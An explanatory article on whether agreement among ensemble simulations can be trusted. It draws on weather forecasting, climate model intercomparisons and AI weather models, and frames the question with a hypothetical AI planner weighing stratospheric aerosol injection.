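# When an AI's ensemble of simulations agrees: should the unanimity be trusted?

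## What an ensemble of simulations is, and what its members share

An ensemble is a set of simulations or predictions of the same thing, called members, that differ in how they are set up. Weather services run ensembles every day to judge how much confidence a forecast deserves, climate scientists compare dozens of climate models, and AI researchers train several neural networks on one task to see where their outputs differ. People in all three fields commonly take agreement among the members as a sign that a prediction is sound, but how reliable that sign is depends on what the members have in common.

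Suppose an AI planner is considering whether to release aerosol into the stratosphere to cool the Earth. It has a world model, a learned model that predicts what follows from a state and an action. It uses this model to run fifty rollouts, which are simulated sequences of events in which the model uses each prediction as input for the next. In all fifty, the planet cools by the intended amount, the monsoons arrive and no harvest fails. Should the planner trust this agreement?

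The case is hypothetical, but it concerns a real proposal, stratospheric aerosol injection. No AI system faces this decision, and nobody has released aerosol on a scale that would cool the planet. McGraw and Polvani explain in *Direct Radiative Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosols on the Tropical Troposphere* (2025) that the method involves releasing reflective particles, typically of sulfuric acid, that reduce the sunlight reaching the surface. The first papers on reflecting sunlight date from the 1960s. Gruener writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (2026) that six decades later, nobody can say whether the world could ever use the method responsibly.

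*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes state, made with finite computing power. Compression leaves things out, and the paper warns that the most important events, including safety-critical failures, may never appear in the training data. The planner's world model can learn about sulfate aerosol in the stratosphere from some observations of volcanic eruptions, but its data on a deliberate and sustained release come from other models. *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (2025) introduced ClimateSuite, a collection of 33,739 simulated years from ten climate models and the first machine-learning dataset to include simulations of aerosol injection. A network trained on ClimateSuite learns to reproduce the behavior of those climate models,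 including their mistakes.

### Four ways to make an ensemble

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to run one model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences grow, and the members show how much the outcome depends on details that nobody can measure exactly. All the members share the same equations, parameter values and list of processes. The planner's fifty rollouts are an ensemble of this kind. Many world models also include random draws, so the same state and action can lead to different next states, and each rollout takes its own draws.

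A real study comes close to the planner's situation. In *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026) warmed the oceans of an atmospheric model called JAX-GCM by 4 degrees. They then used an optimiser to choose how strongly to cool five bands of ocean in each eight-day block, to return land temperatures to those of the model's unwarmed climate. Across ten two-year rollouts, which differed in the optimiser's initial guess, the strategy removed 92.3% of the warming over land, plus or minus 0.4. The rollouts' land temperatures converged after about ten weeks. When the researchers varied the initial state of the atmosphere instead, the scatter was statistically indistinguishable from the scatter across initial guesses.

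So the 0.4 measures how little the result depends on where the run begins. It cannot reflect anything that all ten rollouts leave out. The study imposes the cooling directly on the sea surface, with no aerosol particles and no adjustment by the ocean. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the work an algorithmic demonstration in an idealised problem.

A perturbed-parameter ensemble goes further by running one model many times with different values for its uncertain parameters. Climate models, for example, cannot compute small-scale processes such as cloud formation in full, so they use approximate rules with adjustable numbers that observations only loosely constrain. These numbers vary between members, while the form of the rules stays fixed. Such ensembles can have tens of thousands of members, but as Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2010) point out in *Challenges in combining projections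 from multiple climate models*, every member keeps the structure of the single model.

*Reliability of multi-model and structurally different single-model ensembles* (Yokohata, Annan and colleagues, 2011) gives figures that show how much that matters for estimates of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming of the air at the surface if carbon dioxide doubles. An ensemble made from the British model HadSM3, with 31 parameters varied at once, gave about 2 to 5 degrees. One made from the Japanese model MIROC gave about 4 to 10, and one from the American model CAM gave about 2 to 3. The Japanese and American ranges don't overlap, so someone who had only one of those two ensembles would see none of the values the other produced. Part of the difference comes from how each team chose its parameter values.

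A multi-model ensemble consists of runs from several separately built models. The equations, code and approximations can all differ between models, while each model usually keeps a single set of parameter values. What the models share is harder to list, but it includes whatever all the builders believe or neglect. They often share more, since Yokohata and colleagues note that some members are the same model at another resolution and others may share components.

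Members of an ensemble can also share inputs. McGraw and Polvani put an aerosol layer into two very different models, one that simulates individual storm systems over a stretch of tropical ocean and one that covers the globe in coarse cells. With sea temperatures held fixed, mean tropical rainfall fell by 2.1% in both. But the layer had the same thickness and particle size in both models, and the researchers had copied its optical properties from the global model into the other. Any mistake in those inputs would affect both results. McGraw and Polvani do not treat the match as conclusive. They attribute the key uncertainties to cloud processes that models cannot constrain, and warn that releasing aerosols in the near term would mean going ahead without a reliable forecast of the effect on rain.

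The geoengineering study also replayed its strategy, unchanged, in two learned or partly learned models, NeuralGCM and LUCIE. In both, the strategy restored the patterns of temperature and rainfall better than a flat 4-degree cooling did. That is better evidence than ten rollouts of JAX-GCM alone, but it is hard to say how much better, because JAX-GCM contains the core of NeuralGCM, which computes the large-scale motion of the air. When the researchers searched for a strategy separately in each model, the strategies from JAX-GCM and NeuralGCM both cooled most at 45 degrees north, while the one from LUCIE cooled most in the subtropics and least at 45 north. Dubey and colleagues suspect that LUCIE is wrong, since purely data-driven models are known to be inaccurate in climates unlike their training data. They may be right, but the same pattern would also appear if the shared core had produced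 the match between JAX-GCM and NeuralGCM.

The last kind comes from machine learning. The random seed sets a neural network's initial weights and, usually, the order of its training examples. Training with fifty seeds therefore yields fifty somewhat different networks that share the same design, data and training objective. The networks tend to agree closely where data are plentiful and may diverge where data are thin, so researchers use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. But if all ten climate models behind ClimateSuite omitted a process, no network trained on that collection would learn it, whatever its seed.

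### Spread, and the error that leaves no trace in it

Spread is how far the members differ from one another, usually measured as their standard deviation. It is easy to compute from the members alone. Structural error is an error in how a model represents the world that can't be removed by changing the model's starting data or parameter values. Knutti and colleagues say it shows up in practice when no set of parameters makes the model agree fully with observations, because some processes are absent or only approximated.

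An ensemble involves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, like the next throw of a fair die, and more knowledge does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, like not knowing whether the die is fair, and evidence can reduce it. Random draws inside a rollout represent chance as the model depicts it. Varied parameter values, models and seeds are attempts to sample epistemic uncertainty. Starting conditions are harder to classify. The atmosphere has one actual state, so not knowing it is ignorance, but errors in measuring it grow so fast that forecasters often treat the later weather as chance.

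Fifty rollouts of one world model therefore mostly show the effects of chance, while the worry about aerosol comes mainly from a lack of knowledge. A gambler who wrongly believes a casino's loaded die is fair can simulate a thousand throws at home. Each face will come up about one time in six because he is simulating a fair die, so he can't learn from the results that the casino's die is loaded.

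A little algebra makes this exact. Write the forecast of member *i* as

x<sub>i</sub> = t + c + e<sub>i</sub>

where *t* is the true value, *c* is an error that every member makes, and e<sub>i</sub> is the member's own error, which is as likely to be high as low. Averaging *N* members gives t + c plus the average of the own errors. If the own errors are independent and have standard deviation *s*, that last average has a typical size of s/√N, so it shrinks as members join. The common error *c* does not shrink at all. Nor does it affect the spread, since the difference between any two members is

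x<sub>i</sub> − x<sub>j</sub> = e<sub>i</sub> − e<sub>j</sub>

and *c* has cancelled out. An error that all members make together, and that leaves no trace in their spread for this reason, is a common-mode error.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that particles in the planner's world model stay smaller than real ones would. Smaller particles cool more per tonne, so every rollout overstates the cooling, say by 0.6 degrees. Suppose also that the rollouts' own errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees. With fifty rollouts, these errors contribute about 0.014 degrees to the error of the average, but the average is still wrong by about 0.6 degrees, six times the spread. Forecasters call an ensemble underdispersed when its spread is smaller than its typical error. Five thousand rollouts would reduce the 0.014 to 0.0014 but leave the 0.6 unchanged.

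Which errors count as common depends on the ensemble. All rollouts of this one world model share the 0.6-degree error. In an ensemble that also includes models whose particles grow differently, part of that error is specific to this model, so it shows up in the spread and averaging reduces it. This is the reason to build ensembles from different models, and experience partly supports it. Knutti and colleagues report that the average of many climate models generally matches the present climate better than any single model does. They also examined how the error in local temperature falls as more models are averaged, using 23 models from sixteen institutions, and estimated that about half of the typical error would remain even with infinitely many models of the same quality.

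### Several copies of the morning paper

In section 265 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a person who is unsure when a train leaves and tries to check by remembering the timetable page. Wittgenstein denies that this is a check, because justification "consists in appealing to something independent". The remembered page could confirm the remembered time only if the memory of the page could itself be tested. He compares the person to someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report is true.

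The remark that follows fits a rollout closely, although Wittgenstein was writing about the meaning of words for private sensations, not forecasting. He points out that the imagined result of an imagined experiment is not the result of an experiment. Two sections later, he describes someone justifying the dimensions of an imaginary bridge by load-testing its materials in the imagination. The planner does much the same when it tests a plan for the stratosphere on its own simulation of the stratosphere.

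The image fails in two ways. First, people can test a world model, unlike a remembered timetable, at least where observations exist, and a good record on past cases is independent evidence for the model. For a sustained aerosol release, that record is mostly lacking. Second, the members of an ensemble usually differ from one another, unlike copies of a newspaper. Even a second copy of a newspaper has some use, because it would reveal a smudged digit in the first. Adding members to an ensemble likewise helps correct errors confined to a single member.

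We can measure how close an ensemble's members are to being copies of one another. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) did so for fifteen language models making Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at the size of a quantity. On the main set of questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 means a perfect linear relation and 0 means none. For answers from two different models, the correlation was 0.59. On another of the four question sets, the figures were 0.73 and 0.37. A second answer from the same model is therefore close to a copy of the first, while an answer from a different model is more independent but still shares much of the error. The study did not detect more similar errors among models of the same family than among the rest.

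### Agreement, truth and action

When fifty rollouts all end well, three questions are easy to confuse: whether the rollouts agree, whether their forecast is true, and whether to act on it.

Once agreement is defined, we can tell whether an ensemble's members agree just by looking at them. They can be unanimous on a verdict even if the spread in their results is large. The planner's rollouts all count as "ends well", but if the threshold for that verdict is low enough, they could still differ widely in how much rain falls on India.

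Whether the forecast is true depends on the stratosphere. Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*, the plan that Gruener's article presents, devotes a phase of outdoor research to testing whether sulfate aerosols mix and spread around the globe as the models predict. It estimates that this phase would take four to eleven years and cost between 270 million and 1.14 billion dollars. Another fifty rollouts would cost very little by comparison, but they would all be run on the assumption that the models are right about how the aerosols mix and spread.

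Whether to act on a forecast also depends on the goal, the alternatives, and how bad a mistake would be. In the geoengineering study, the researchers gave the optimiser a second, cruder goal of restoring only the average temperature over land. All three models then concentrated the cooling on the equator. In JAX-GCM this restored the average but also dried out the tropical rain belt. The models agreed, and their forecast of the average temperature may have been right, but the plan would have been a bad one for anyone who cared about rain. Conversely, when an action is cheap and easy to undo, it can be sensible to follow a forecast that half the members contradict.

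## Spread and reliability: what weather forecasters learned

Weather forecasters have tested the link between agreement and accuracy more often than anyone else. They can check each forecast against the weather within a week or two, and they have built up a long record of forecasts and outcomes. A planner considering an aerosol release has no such record, but the forecasters' record can show how much an ensemble's spread reveals about its error after decades of skilled work on the ensemble.

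### Two checks on an ensemble

Forecasters get probabilities from an ensemble by counting. If 15 of 50 members predict frost, the probability of frost is 30%. The ensemble is reliable if frost occurs on about 30% of the days with that forecast, and if the same holds for other probabilities and events. Reliability alone is easy to achieve. Rodwell and Wernli point out in *Uncertainty growth and forecast reliability during extratropical cyclogenesis* that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of an event every day is perfectly reliable. Forecasters therefore also want sharpness, meaning probabilities close to 0 or 1. A unanimous forecast is as sharp as possible, so it is reliable only if such forecasts almost always come true.

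The idea behind this definition is that reality should look like one more member of the ensemble. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, express this as exchangeability, which means that swapping the true value with a member in every forecast would leave the statistics unchanged. Forecasters test for this in two standard ways.

One is to compare spread with error. If reality behaves like a member, it should typically lie about as far from the average of the members as a member does. Over many forecasts with *n* members,

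mean squared error of the ensemble average = (n + 1)/n × average variance of the members

For fifty members the factor is 1.02, so the spread and the typical error should be almost equal. Forecasters usually report the ratio of spread to error. It is 1 for a reliable ensemble, below 1 for an underdispersed one, and above 1 for an overdispersed one, whose members differ too much.

Even a reliable ensemble has a common error, the *c* in x<sub>i</sub> = t + c + e<sub>i</sub>, because the atmosphere takes a single course and the average of many possible courses will miss it by some amount. The equation implies that *c* is typically as large as the spread in a reliable ensemble. But *c* does not affect the spread on any given day, so forecasters can use the spread to judge the size of *c* only because they have checked, over many past days, that the two usually match.

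The other check is the rank histogram. Fifty temperature forecasts, sorted from coldest to warmest, leave 51 places where the real temperature can fall: below them all, between two neighbours, or above them all. Forecasters record the place for many such ensembles and plot the counts as bars. If the ensemble is reliable, each place is equally likely, so each bar holds about 2% of the cases and the histogram is flat. If the members are too close together, the real temperature falls outside their range too often, and the two end bars rise to form a U. A dome suggests too much spread, and a slope suggests a warm or cold bias.

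Suppose, with invented numbers, that fifty members have a spread of 1 degree and share a bias of 2 degrees, which makes them all too warm on half the days and all too cold on the other half. Reality also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 degree around the value where the members should have been centred. The mean squared error of their average is then

2² + 1² + 1²/50 ≈ 5.02

so the typical error is about 2.2 degrees, more than twice the spread. The most extreme of fifty members usually lies a little over 2 degrees from their centre. On a day when the members are too warm, the coldest one therefore barely gets past the middle of the range where reality is likely to be, and reality turns out colder still about 40% of the time. Over all days, each end bar of the histogram holds about 20% of the cases. In a reliable ensemble the two end bars together would hold about 4%.

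If the bias always went the same way, all of the 40% would be in one end bar. Forecasters can correct that fairly easily by measuring the bias on past forecasts and subtracting it. Errors that the members share but that change direction from day to day are harder to correct, and they produce the U. Both checks need a record of what happened, so nobody can run them on the members alone.

### Ensembles that were too confident

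The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the American weather service both began running ensembles operationally in 1992. Each ran a single model from slightly different starting conditions, and the members turned out to be too similar. *Investigation of the Linear Variance Calibration Using an Idealized Stochastic Ensemble* (Kolczynski, Stauffer and colleagues) cites many studies, including work from 1997, that found most weather ensembles underdispersed.

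The same researchers had compared the variance of an American short-range ensemble's wind forecasts with the variance of its errors. The best-fitting line was

error variance = 0.502 × ensemble variance + 3.007

If this line continued down to an ensemble variance of zero, the error variance would still be about 3 when every member agreed exactly. When the ensemble variance was above about 6, it was larger than the error variance. The ensemble was therefore most overconfident when its members agreed most.

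Part of this pattern comes from chance in small samples. Kolczynski and colleagues simulated a perfect ensemble of 20 members, where the true slope was 1, and still measured a slope of about 0.7. When 20 members happen to land close together, the real uncertainty is usually larger than their spread suggests. This effect faded only with more than 200 members. Adding members therefore gives a better estimate of how much a model's forecasts vary, but it doesn't correct errors the members share.

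Ensemble forecasts are still overconfident after thirty years of work, at least near the ground. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) examined how ECMWF's fifty-member ensemble forecast air temperature over land in 2022. The ratio of spread to error was 0.65 to 0.7 at short lead times and rose to about 0.88 at five days. The actual temperature was above all the members' forecasts far more often than it was below them all.

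The consequences were worst for record heat. Depending on the lead time, 39 to 45% of local heat records in 2022 were hotter than every member. Two well-calibrated AI ensembles in the same study missed between 9 and 21%. They are a fairer comparison than the 2% of all days that should be warmer than a reliable ensemble's warmest member, because records fall on unusually warm days, and even a reliable ensemble will miss more of those.

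Wessel and colleagues also followed the forecasts for London on 19 July 2022, when a heatwave broke the local temperature record. Four and a half days ahead, the ECMWF ensemble looked much like the AI ensembles. As the day approached, its members converged on temperatures that were too low. Both 36 and 12 hours ahead, all fifty members forecast temperatures below the one observed. Anyone who took closer agreement as a sign of a better forecast would have become more confident as the members converged, even though their forecasts were too low.

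### What each remedy can reach

Forecasters have tried to make their ensembles less overconfident in four main ways, and each works on a different part of the error.

Better starting conditions address uncertainty about the current state of the atmosphere. Rodwell and Wernli describe how ECMWF makes fifty separate estimates of the current weather, each from observations with random errors added, and starts one ensemble member from each estimate. ECMWF then adds disturbances called singular vectors, patterns chosen because they grow fastest over the first days of the forecast. All fifty members use the same equations, so neither step accounts for errors in them.

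Stochastic physics represents model error by adding randomness to the equations themselves. ECMWF's model uses approximate rules for clouds and other small-scale processes. At each step, ECMWF multiplies the combined effect of these rules by a random factor that differs between members and varies over space and time. In experiments on developing storms, Rodwell and Wernli found that stochastic physics accounted for up to a quarter of the spread after two days, and the singular vectors for up to another quarter.

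This method accounts for some of the model's errors, but only those that resemble random variation in the rules' output. If the rules give no rain, multiplying their output by a random factor still gives no rain, and a process the model omits is missing from every member. Climate scientists who vary a model's parameters face a similar limit.

Recalibration takes a different approach, using past forecasts and outcomes to correct new forecasts. One common method replaces the members with a bell curve. If *m* is the average of the members and s² their variance, then apart from a seasonal correction the curve has

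mean = a + b·m

variance = γ + δ·s²

Forecasters fit the four constants to past cases. The constants *a* and *b* correct biases in the average, and δ scales the spread. For an ensemble that agrees too readily, γ matters most because it sets a minimum uncertainty, based on the members' past errors, that remains even when they all agree.

Wessel and colleagues fitted such curves to ECMWF forecasts from 2018 and 2019 and applied them to 2022. The overall score for temperature forecasts three days ahead improved by 14%. The share of heat records that exceeded every member's forecast fell from 39–45% to 9–16%. The correction overshot, though. Records occurred about 1.5 times as often as the raw ensemble predicted, but only 0.72 times as often as the recalibrated ensemble predicted.

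Recalibration can therefore allow for an error that the simulations share, even if no one knows its cause, as long as the error showed up in past cases that resemble the new one. This condition is hard for the aerosol planner to meet, because estimating γ for a sustained release would require a set of earlier releases whose results it had predicted and then observed.

The fourth remedy is to combine ensembles from different models, which can help even though the combination includes forecasts from weaker models. Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2008) studied why in *Can multi-model combination really enhance the prediction skill of probabilistic ensemble forecasts?*, using artificial forecasts whose skill and overconfidence they could set. A combination could beat the best single model only if the single-model ensembles were overconfident. In that case, combining them widened the spread and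 reduced the error of the average, and even adding a poor model could help. Seasonal temperature forecasts from real models showed the same pattern.

The invented ensemble, with a spread of 1 degree and a bias of 2 degrees in either direction, shows why. It can be combined with a second ensemble of equal quality from another model, whose bias changes direction independently. On half the days the two biases are opposite, so the average of all hundred members is off by only about 1 degree, and their spread is about 2.2 degrees. On the other half, both biases are in the same direction, so the spread is 1 degree and the error about 2.2, as with the first ensemble alone.

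Over all days, the combined ensemble's typical spread and typical error are both about 1.7 degrees, whereas neither model's spread matched its error. But on days when the two models agree, the combined ensemble is as overconfident as each model was alone. The average improves only because of the days when they disagree. If the two models always made the same mistake, combining them would change nothing.

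### Storms that almost every member missed

Hurricane Otis struck near Acapulco, Mexico, on the night of 24 to 25 October 2023. According to the Royal Meteorological Society's *Otis teaches a terrifying lesson in rapid hurricane intensification*, the official forecast about a day earlier predicted a tropical storm with winds of 70 miles per hour. Otis arrived as a category 5 hurricane with winds of 165 miles per hour. The destructive potential of wind grows with the cube of its speed, so Otis's was about thirteen times that of the forecast storm.

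The models had given almost no warning. Moody's' *Otis becomes Mexico's strongest landfalling Pacific hurricane on record* reports that early on 24 October, no single-run model showed the storm about to strengthen rapidly, and only a few members of the European and American ensembles predicted a strong storm. The Eyewall's *Trying to make sense of why Otis exploded en route to Acapulco* adds that none of the most reliable tropical models predicted that Otis would become a hurricane. By late that morning, human forecasters were predicting winds of 90 miles per hour, well above the models but still far too low.

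A single missed storm doesn't prove that an ensemble is unreliable. The actual weather should fall outside the range of even a reliable fifty-member ensemble in about one forecast out of 25, and weather services issue thousands of forecasts. But Otis intensified rapidly, which models often fail to predict. Moody's cites an estimate by Mark DeMaria, a former government hurricane forecaster, that current models correctly predict only 32% of cases of rapid intensification. Researchers later simulated Otis again with finer grids and other rules for convection, and none of their runs reproduced how quickly it strengthened, so the problem evidently wasn't just an unlucky choice of starting conditions.

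Two separately built models made similar mistakes about a more recent storm, Hurricane Isaias, which hit Destin, Florida, in October 2026. Lowry (2026) reports in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that the European and American physics-based ensembles both placed the landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, with track errors more than double the five-year average. Someone who checked one ensemble against the other would have found support for a forecast that was wrong in both place and time. The AI ensembles predicted a faster storm on a track farther east, and Google DeepMind's predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, three days ahead.

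### Evidence on the other side

Ensembles can also spread too widely. Rodwell and Wernli examined ECMWF's two-day forecasts for the North Atlantic in the winter of 2020–21 and found that the members appeared to differ too much, particularly where storms were developing. This may be partly due to singular vectors, extra disturbances that forecasters had added to increase the spread. Rodwell and Wernli suggest that the fifty estimates of the starting state may now represent its uncertainty well enough for ECMWF to reduce these disturbances.

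Some longer-range forecasts also seem underconfident. If reality behaves like another member of an ensemble, the ensemble's average should predict reality about as well as it predicts one of its own members. In several forecasting systems, it has predicted reality better. Scientists call this the signal-to-noise paradox, because the real atmosphere seems more predictable than the model's version of it. The best-known case is the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure that strongly affects European winters. In forecasting systems like these, the members can disagree widely even though their average is a good forecast.

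Roberts and Vitart (2025), in *Ensemble Reliability and the Signal-to-Noise Paradox in ECMWF Subseasonal Forecasts*, tested how robust the paradox is in ECMWF's model. They divided the correlation between the ensemble average and reality by the correlation between the average and the members, a ratio that should be 1. In forecasts with 100 members from 80 start dates between 2001 and 2020, it was about 1.5 for winter averages over days 16 to 45. But at some lead times, the statistics formed combinations that would be impossible in a large enough sample, so chance must have played a part. With 3,120 start dates between 1959 and 2023, a coarser version of the model and ten members, the ratio for daily forecasts was about 1 throughout. For this model, at least, the paradox may be partly due to the small number of cases.

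Dirkson and Buehner raise a more basic problem, which is that an unreliable ensemble can pass both standard checks. They show that the expected gap between the squared spread and the squared error is

−(Δμ)² + Δσ² − 2ΔΣ

Here Δμ is the model's average bias, and Δσ² is how much a member's variance over the whole period exceeds reality's. ΔΣ is the difference between the members' covariance with each other and their covariance with reality. All three are zero for a reliable ensemble, but the sum can also be zero when nonzero terms cancel.

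In one simulated example, the members vary too little from one forecast to the next, with a variance of 0.6 where reality has 1, so the model understates every departure from normal. With the covariances chosen for the example, reality departs from normal about 1.4 times as far as the ensemble average does. This hardly matters on ordinary days, but when the members predict an unusually hot day, reality is hotter than most of them. Yet the spread matches the error and the rank histogram is flat, because the other days offset the failures on extreme days.

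The researchers found a similar cancellation in Canada's operational ensemble. In five-day summer forecasts over the southeastern United States, the members varied too much over the season, and forecasts of unusual warmth came true less often than they should have. After they subtracted the average bias, the spread matched the error and the rank histogram was roughly flat, but the ensemble still predicted extreme warmth too often.

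Even a U-shaped histogram can mislead. In another simulated case, each member varied twice as much as reality, and both checks indicated too little spread. The right correction was to halve every member's departure from normal, which also halved the spread. Adding random noise would have given perfect results on both checks but worse forecasts. Dirkson and Buehner recommend measuring the average bias, the variance and the correlations separately.

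The two checks are still useful. A reliable ensemble will pass them, so a clear failure is evidence of a fault. But passing them is only weak evidence that the ensemble is reliable on the particular days when its members agree on something unusual.

A more direct way to examine agreement is to sort forecasts by spread and check whether the errors are smaller when the spread is smaller. Rupp, Spaeth and Birner (2026), in *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows*, did this for ECMWF forecasts two to six weeks ahead. Closer agreement went with smaller errors over northern Europe and parts of the Pacific, but there was little or no connection over eastern Canada, even with 100 ensemble members.

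### Ensembles of AI weather models

AI weather models learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of motion, and they need so little computing power that large ensembles are easy to make. Forecasters learned early that varying the starting conditions alone does not produce enough spread. *Understanding Similarities and Differences* (2025) reports that when the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) built an ensemble from DeepMind's GraphCast model, the developers also had to give the members thirty different sets of network weights.

 

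With suitable training, the best AI ensembles are now well calibrated on ordinary weather. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) describes a nine-member ensemble tested on the weather of 2020. From the third day on, its spread was within 4% of its error for every quantity examined. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports nearly flat rank histograms for another system. In its one-day forecasts, the two end bars together held between 3.1 and 5.5% of the cases, compared with 4% for a calibrated ensemble.

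This calibration depends on what the developers train the model to do. Many use the continuous ranked probability score, which penalises an ensemble both for missing the truth and for having too much or too little spread. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) compares a model trained on this score with a diffusion model, which produces forecasts by gradually removing noise. The model trained on the score was better calibrated overall, while the diffusion model produced sharper and more coherent storms. Training on an ensemble score does not guarantee good calibration, however. The ACE2.5 developers trained their model on one, but its ensemble had too little spread when they removed either of two design features.

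An ensemble can also be calibrated for one quantity and not for another. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) describes ensembles made by adding random changes to the weights of a single trained network. Their spread was about right at individual points on the map but could be far too large for the average over the whole map, up to three times the error after ten days in one configuration. A good record on local temperature therefore doesn't show that an ensemble is reliable for a global average, which is what the aerosol planner cares about.

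Record extremes are a harder test because they lie outside what the model saw in training for that place and season. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected 162,751 local heat records from 2020, along with cold and wind records. They compared three AI models, each producing a single forecast, against ECMWF's single high-resolution run. The AI models predicted too few records and made them too mild. Their error grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the event broke the old record, as if their predictions had a soft upper limit. The models also tended to fail on the same events, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because they share training data. Three separately designed networks could therefore all wrongly agree that no record was coming.

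Wessel and colleagues dispute the comparison. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the most extreme of them. The physics-based run is one possible outcome, so it can be more extreme than the average. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the ranking also depends on the score. The physics-based model tended to do best on scores that counted only the records that occurred. The AI models generally did better on scores that also penalise false alarms, which the physics-based model produced more often.

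When Wessel and colleagues compared full ensembles, the AI systems did better. Of the heat records in 2022, 9 to 17% were hotter than every member of DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, compared with 39 to 45% for the ECMWF ensemble. WeatherNext 2 also gave records about the right probability overall, with 0.97 records occurring for each one it predicted. The study covers one year and one variable, and the result depends partly on which reconstruction of past weather is treated as the truth. The AI ensembles also did better when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but by a smaller margin. Of the station records, 50 to 52% were hotter than all their members, compared with 62 to 63% for ECMWF's.

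This is good evidence that an AI ensemble can stay reliable somewhat beyond its local training data. But a network trained on the whole globe may have learned about temperatures new to London from places like Seville, where they have occurred before. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar explanation for GraphCast's good forecast of the unprecedented rain in Dubai in 2024, which may have resembled earlier extremes elsewhere. A sustained layer of aerosol has no such counterpart elsewhere for a network to learn from.

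AI ensembles can also share large errors on events that do appear in their training data. Lowry (2026) reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that ECMWF's AI model predicted hurricane tracks well in 2025 but made the storms far too weak. Its intensity forecasts were worse than a simple estimate from past storms. In August 2026 ECMWF introduced a correction that cut the intensity error by a factor of three in tests on the 2025 season. The correction applies only to the single forecast so far, and Lowry advises readers to remain wary when the AI ensemble predicts weak storms.

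NOAA now combines different models in its daily forecasting. Its hybrid ensemble joins 31 members of its physics-based ensemble with 31 from an AI ensemble based on GraphCast. NOAA (2025) reports that the hybrid outperforms both ensembles across all major atmospheric fields, on measures that include the ratio of spread to error. We would expect this from Weigel and colleagues' result if the separate ensembles were overconfident. *Understanding Similarities and Differences* examines one winter and one summer case, and in both, earlier versions of the two ensembles were underdispersed until about the tenth day.

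The two halves are not fully independent, since the AI members start from the physics-based ensemble's estimates of the current weather. In those two cases, the two ensembles' maps of where their members disagreed had a correlation of about 0.8. The hybrid also predicts hurricane intensity less accurately than the physics-based ensemble, although it predicts hurricane tracks better. Adding 31 members that tend to make strong storms too weak would make the intensity forecasts less accurate, and it would shift the combined forecast in the wrong direction for a storm like Otis.

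## Structural error: what climate models get wrong together

Weather forecasters can correct an error their simulations share once it has shown up in enough past forecasts. Climate scientists rarely get that chance. Their projections simulate how the climate would respond to an assumed scenario, such as a particular path of emissions, usually decades ahead. To score projections for 2100 the way forecasters score forecasts of next week's temperatures, scientists would need many centuries of outcomes, with a projection made before each one.

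Knutti and colleagues note that scientists have to judge climate models indirectly, by how well the models represent known processes and reproduce the past and present climate. This is of limited help because, across the models they studied, how well a model simulated the present climate was only weakly related to how much change it predicted. Two models can therefore match today's climate about equally well and still predict different futures.

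Scientists often treat agreement between climate models as a reason for confidence. Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010), in *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, searched six leading climate journals back to 1990 and found 118 articles in which researchers did this. They also discuss a widely reported study of the American Southwest, in which eighteen of nineteen models agreed that the region would become drier over the next hundred years. Very few researchers had asked how independent the models were.

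### Many models against one

Yokohata and colleagues tested six ensembles with the rank histogram, which shows whether reality falls within the members' range as often as it should. Forecasters build this chart from many days of forecasts. The researchers had only one present-day climate to compare against, so they used places instead of days. At each point on a world map, they ranked the observed long-term average among the members' values.

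They did this for nine quantities, including air temperature, rainfall, sea-level pressure and the flows of sunlight and heat at the top of the atmosphere. For the two ensembles that simulated the 20th century, they also tested the warming trend from 1960 to 1999. To allow for measurement error, they added random noise to the model values, with the amount of noise scaled to the difference between two sets of observations for each quantity.

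Two of the ensembles came from the third phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. The other four were perturbed-parameter ensembles, each made from a single model. A quantity failed the test if its histogram was too uneven to attribute to chance at the 5% level.

| Ensemble | Members | Parameters varied | Quantities that failed |
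|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP3 models, full ocean | 10 or more | none | 0 of 10 |
| CMIP3 models, simplified ocean | 10 or more | none | 1 of 9 |
| HadCM3 (British, full ocean) | 17 | 31 | 2 of 10 |
| HadSM3 (British, simplified ocean) | 128 | 31 | 3 of 9 |
| MIROC3.2 (Japanese) | 32 | 13 | 6 of 9 |
| CAM3.1 (American) | 100 | 15 | 8 of 9 |

Chance alone would produce about one failure in nineteen tests, so the multi-model ensembles essentially passed. Their histograms were flat or slightly domed, which suggests that their spread was about right or a little too wide. The two largest single-model ensembles had 128 and 100 members, yet they failed more tests than the multi-model ensembles, which each combined ten to twenty models.

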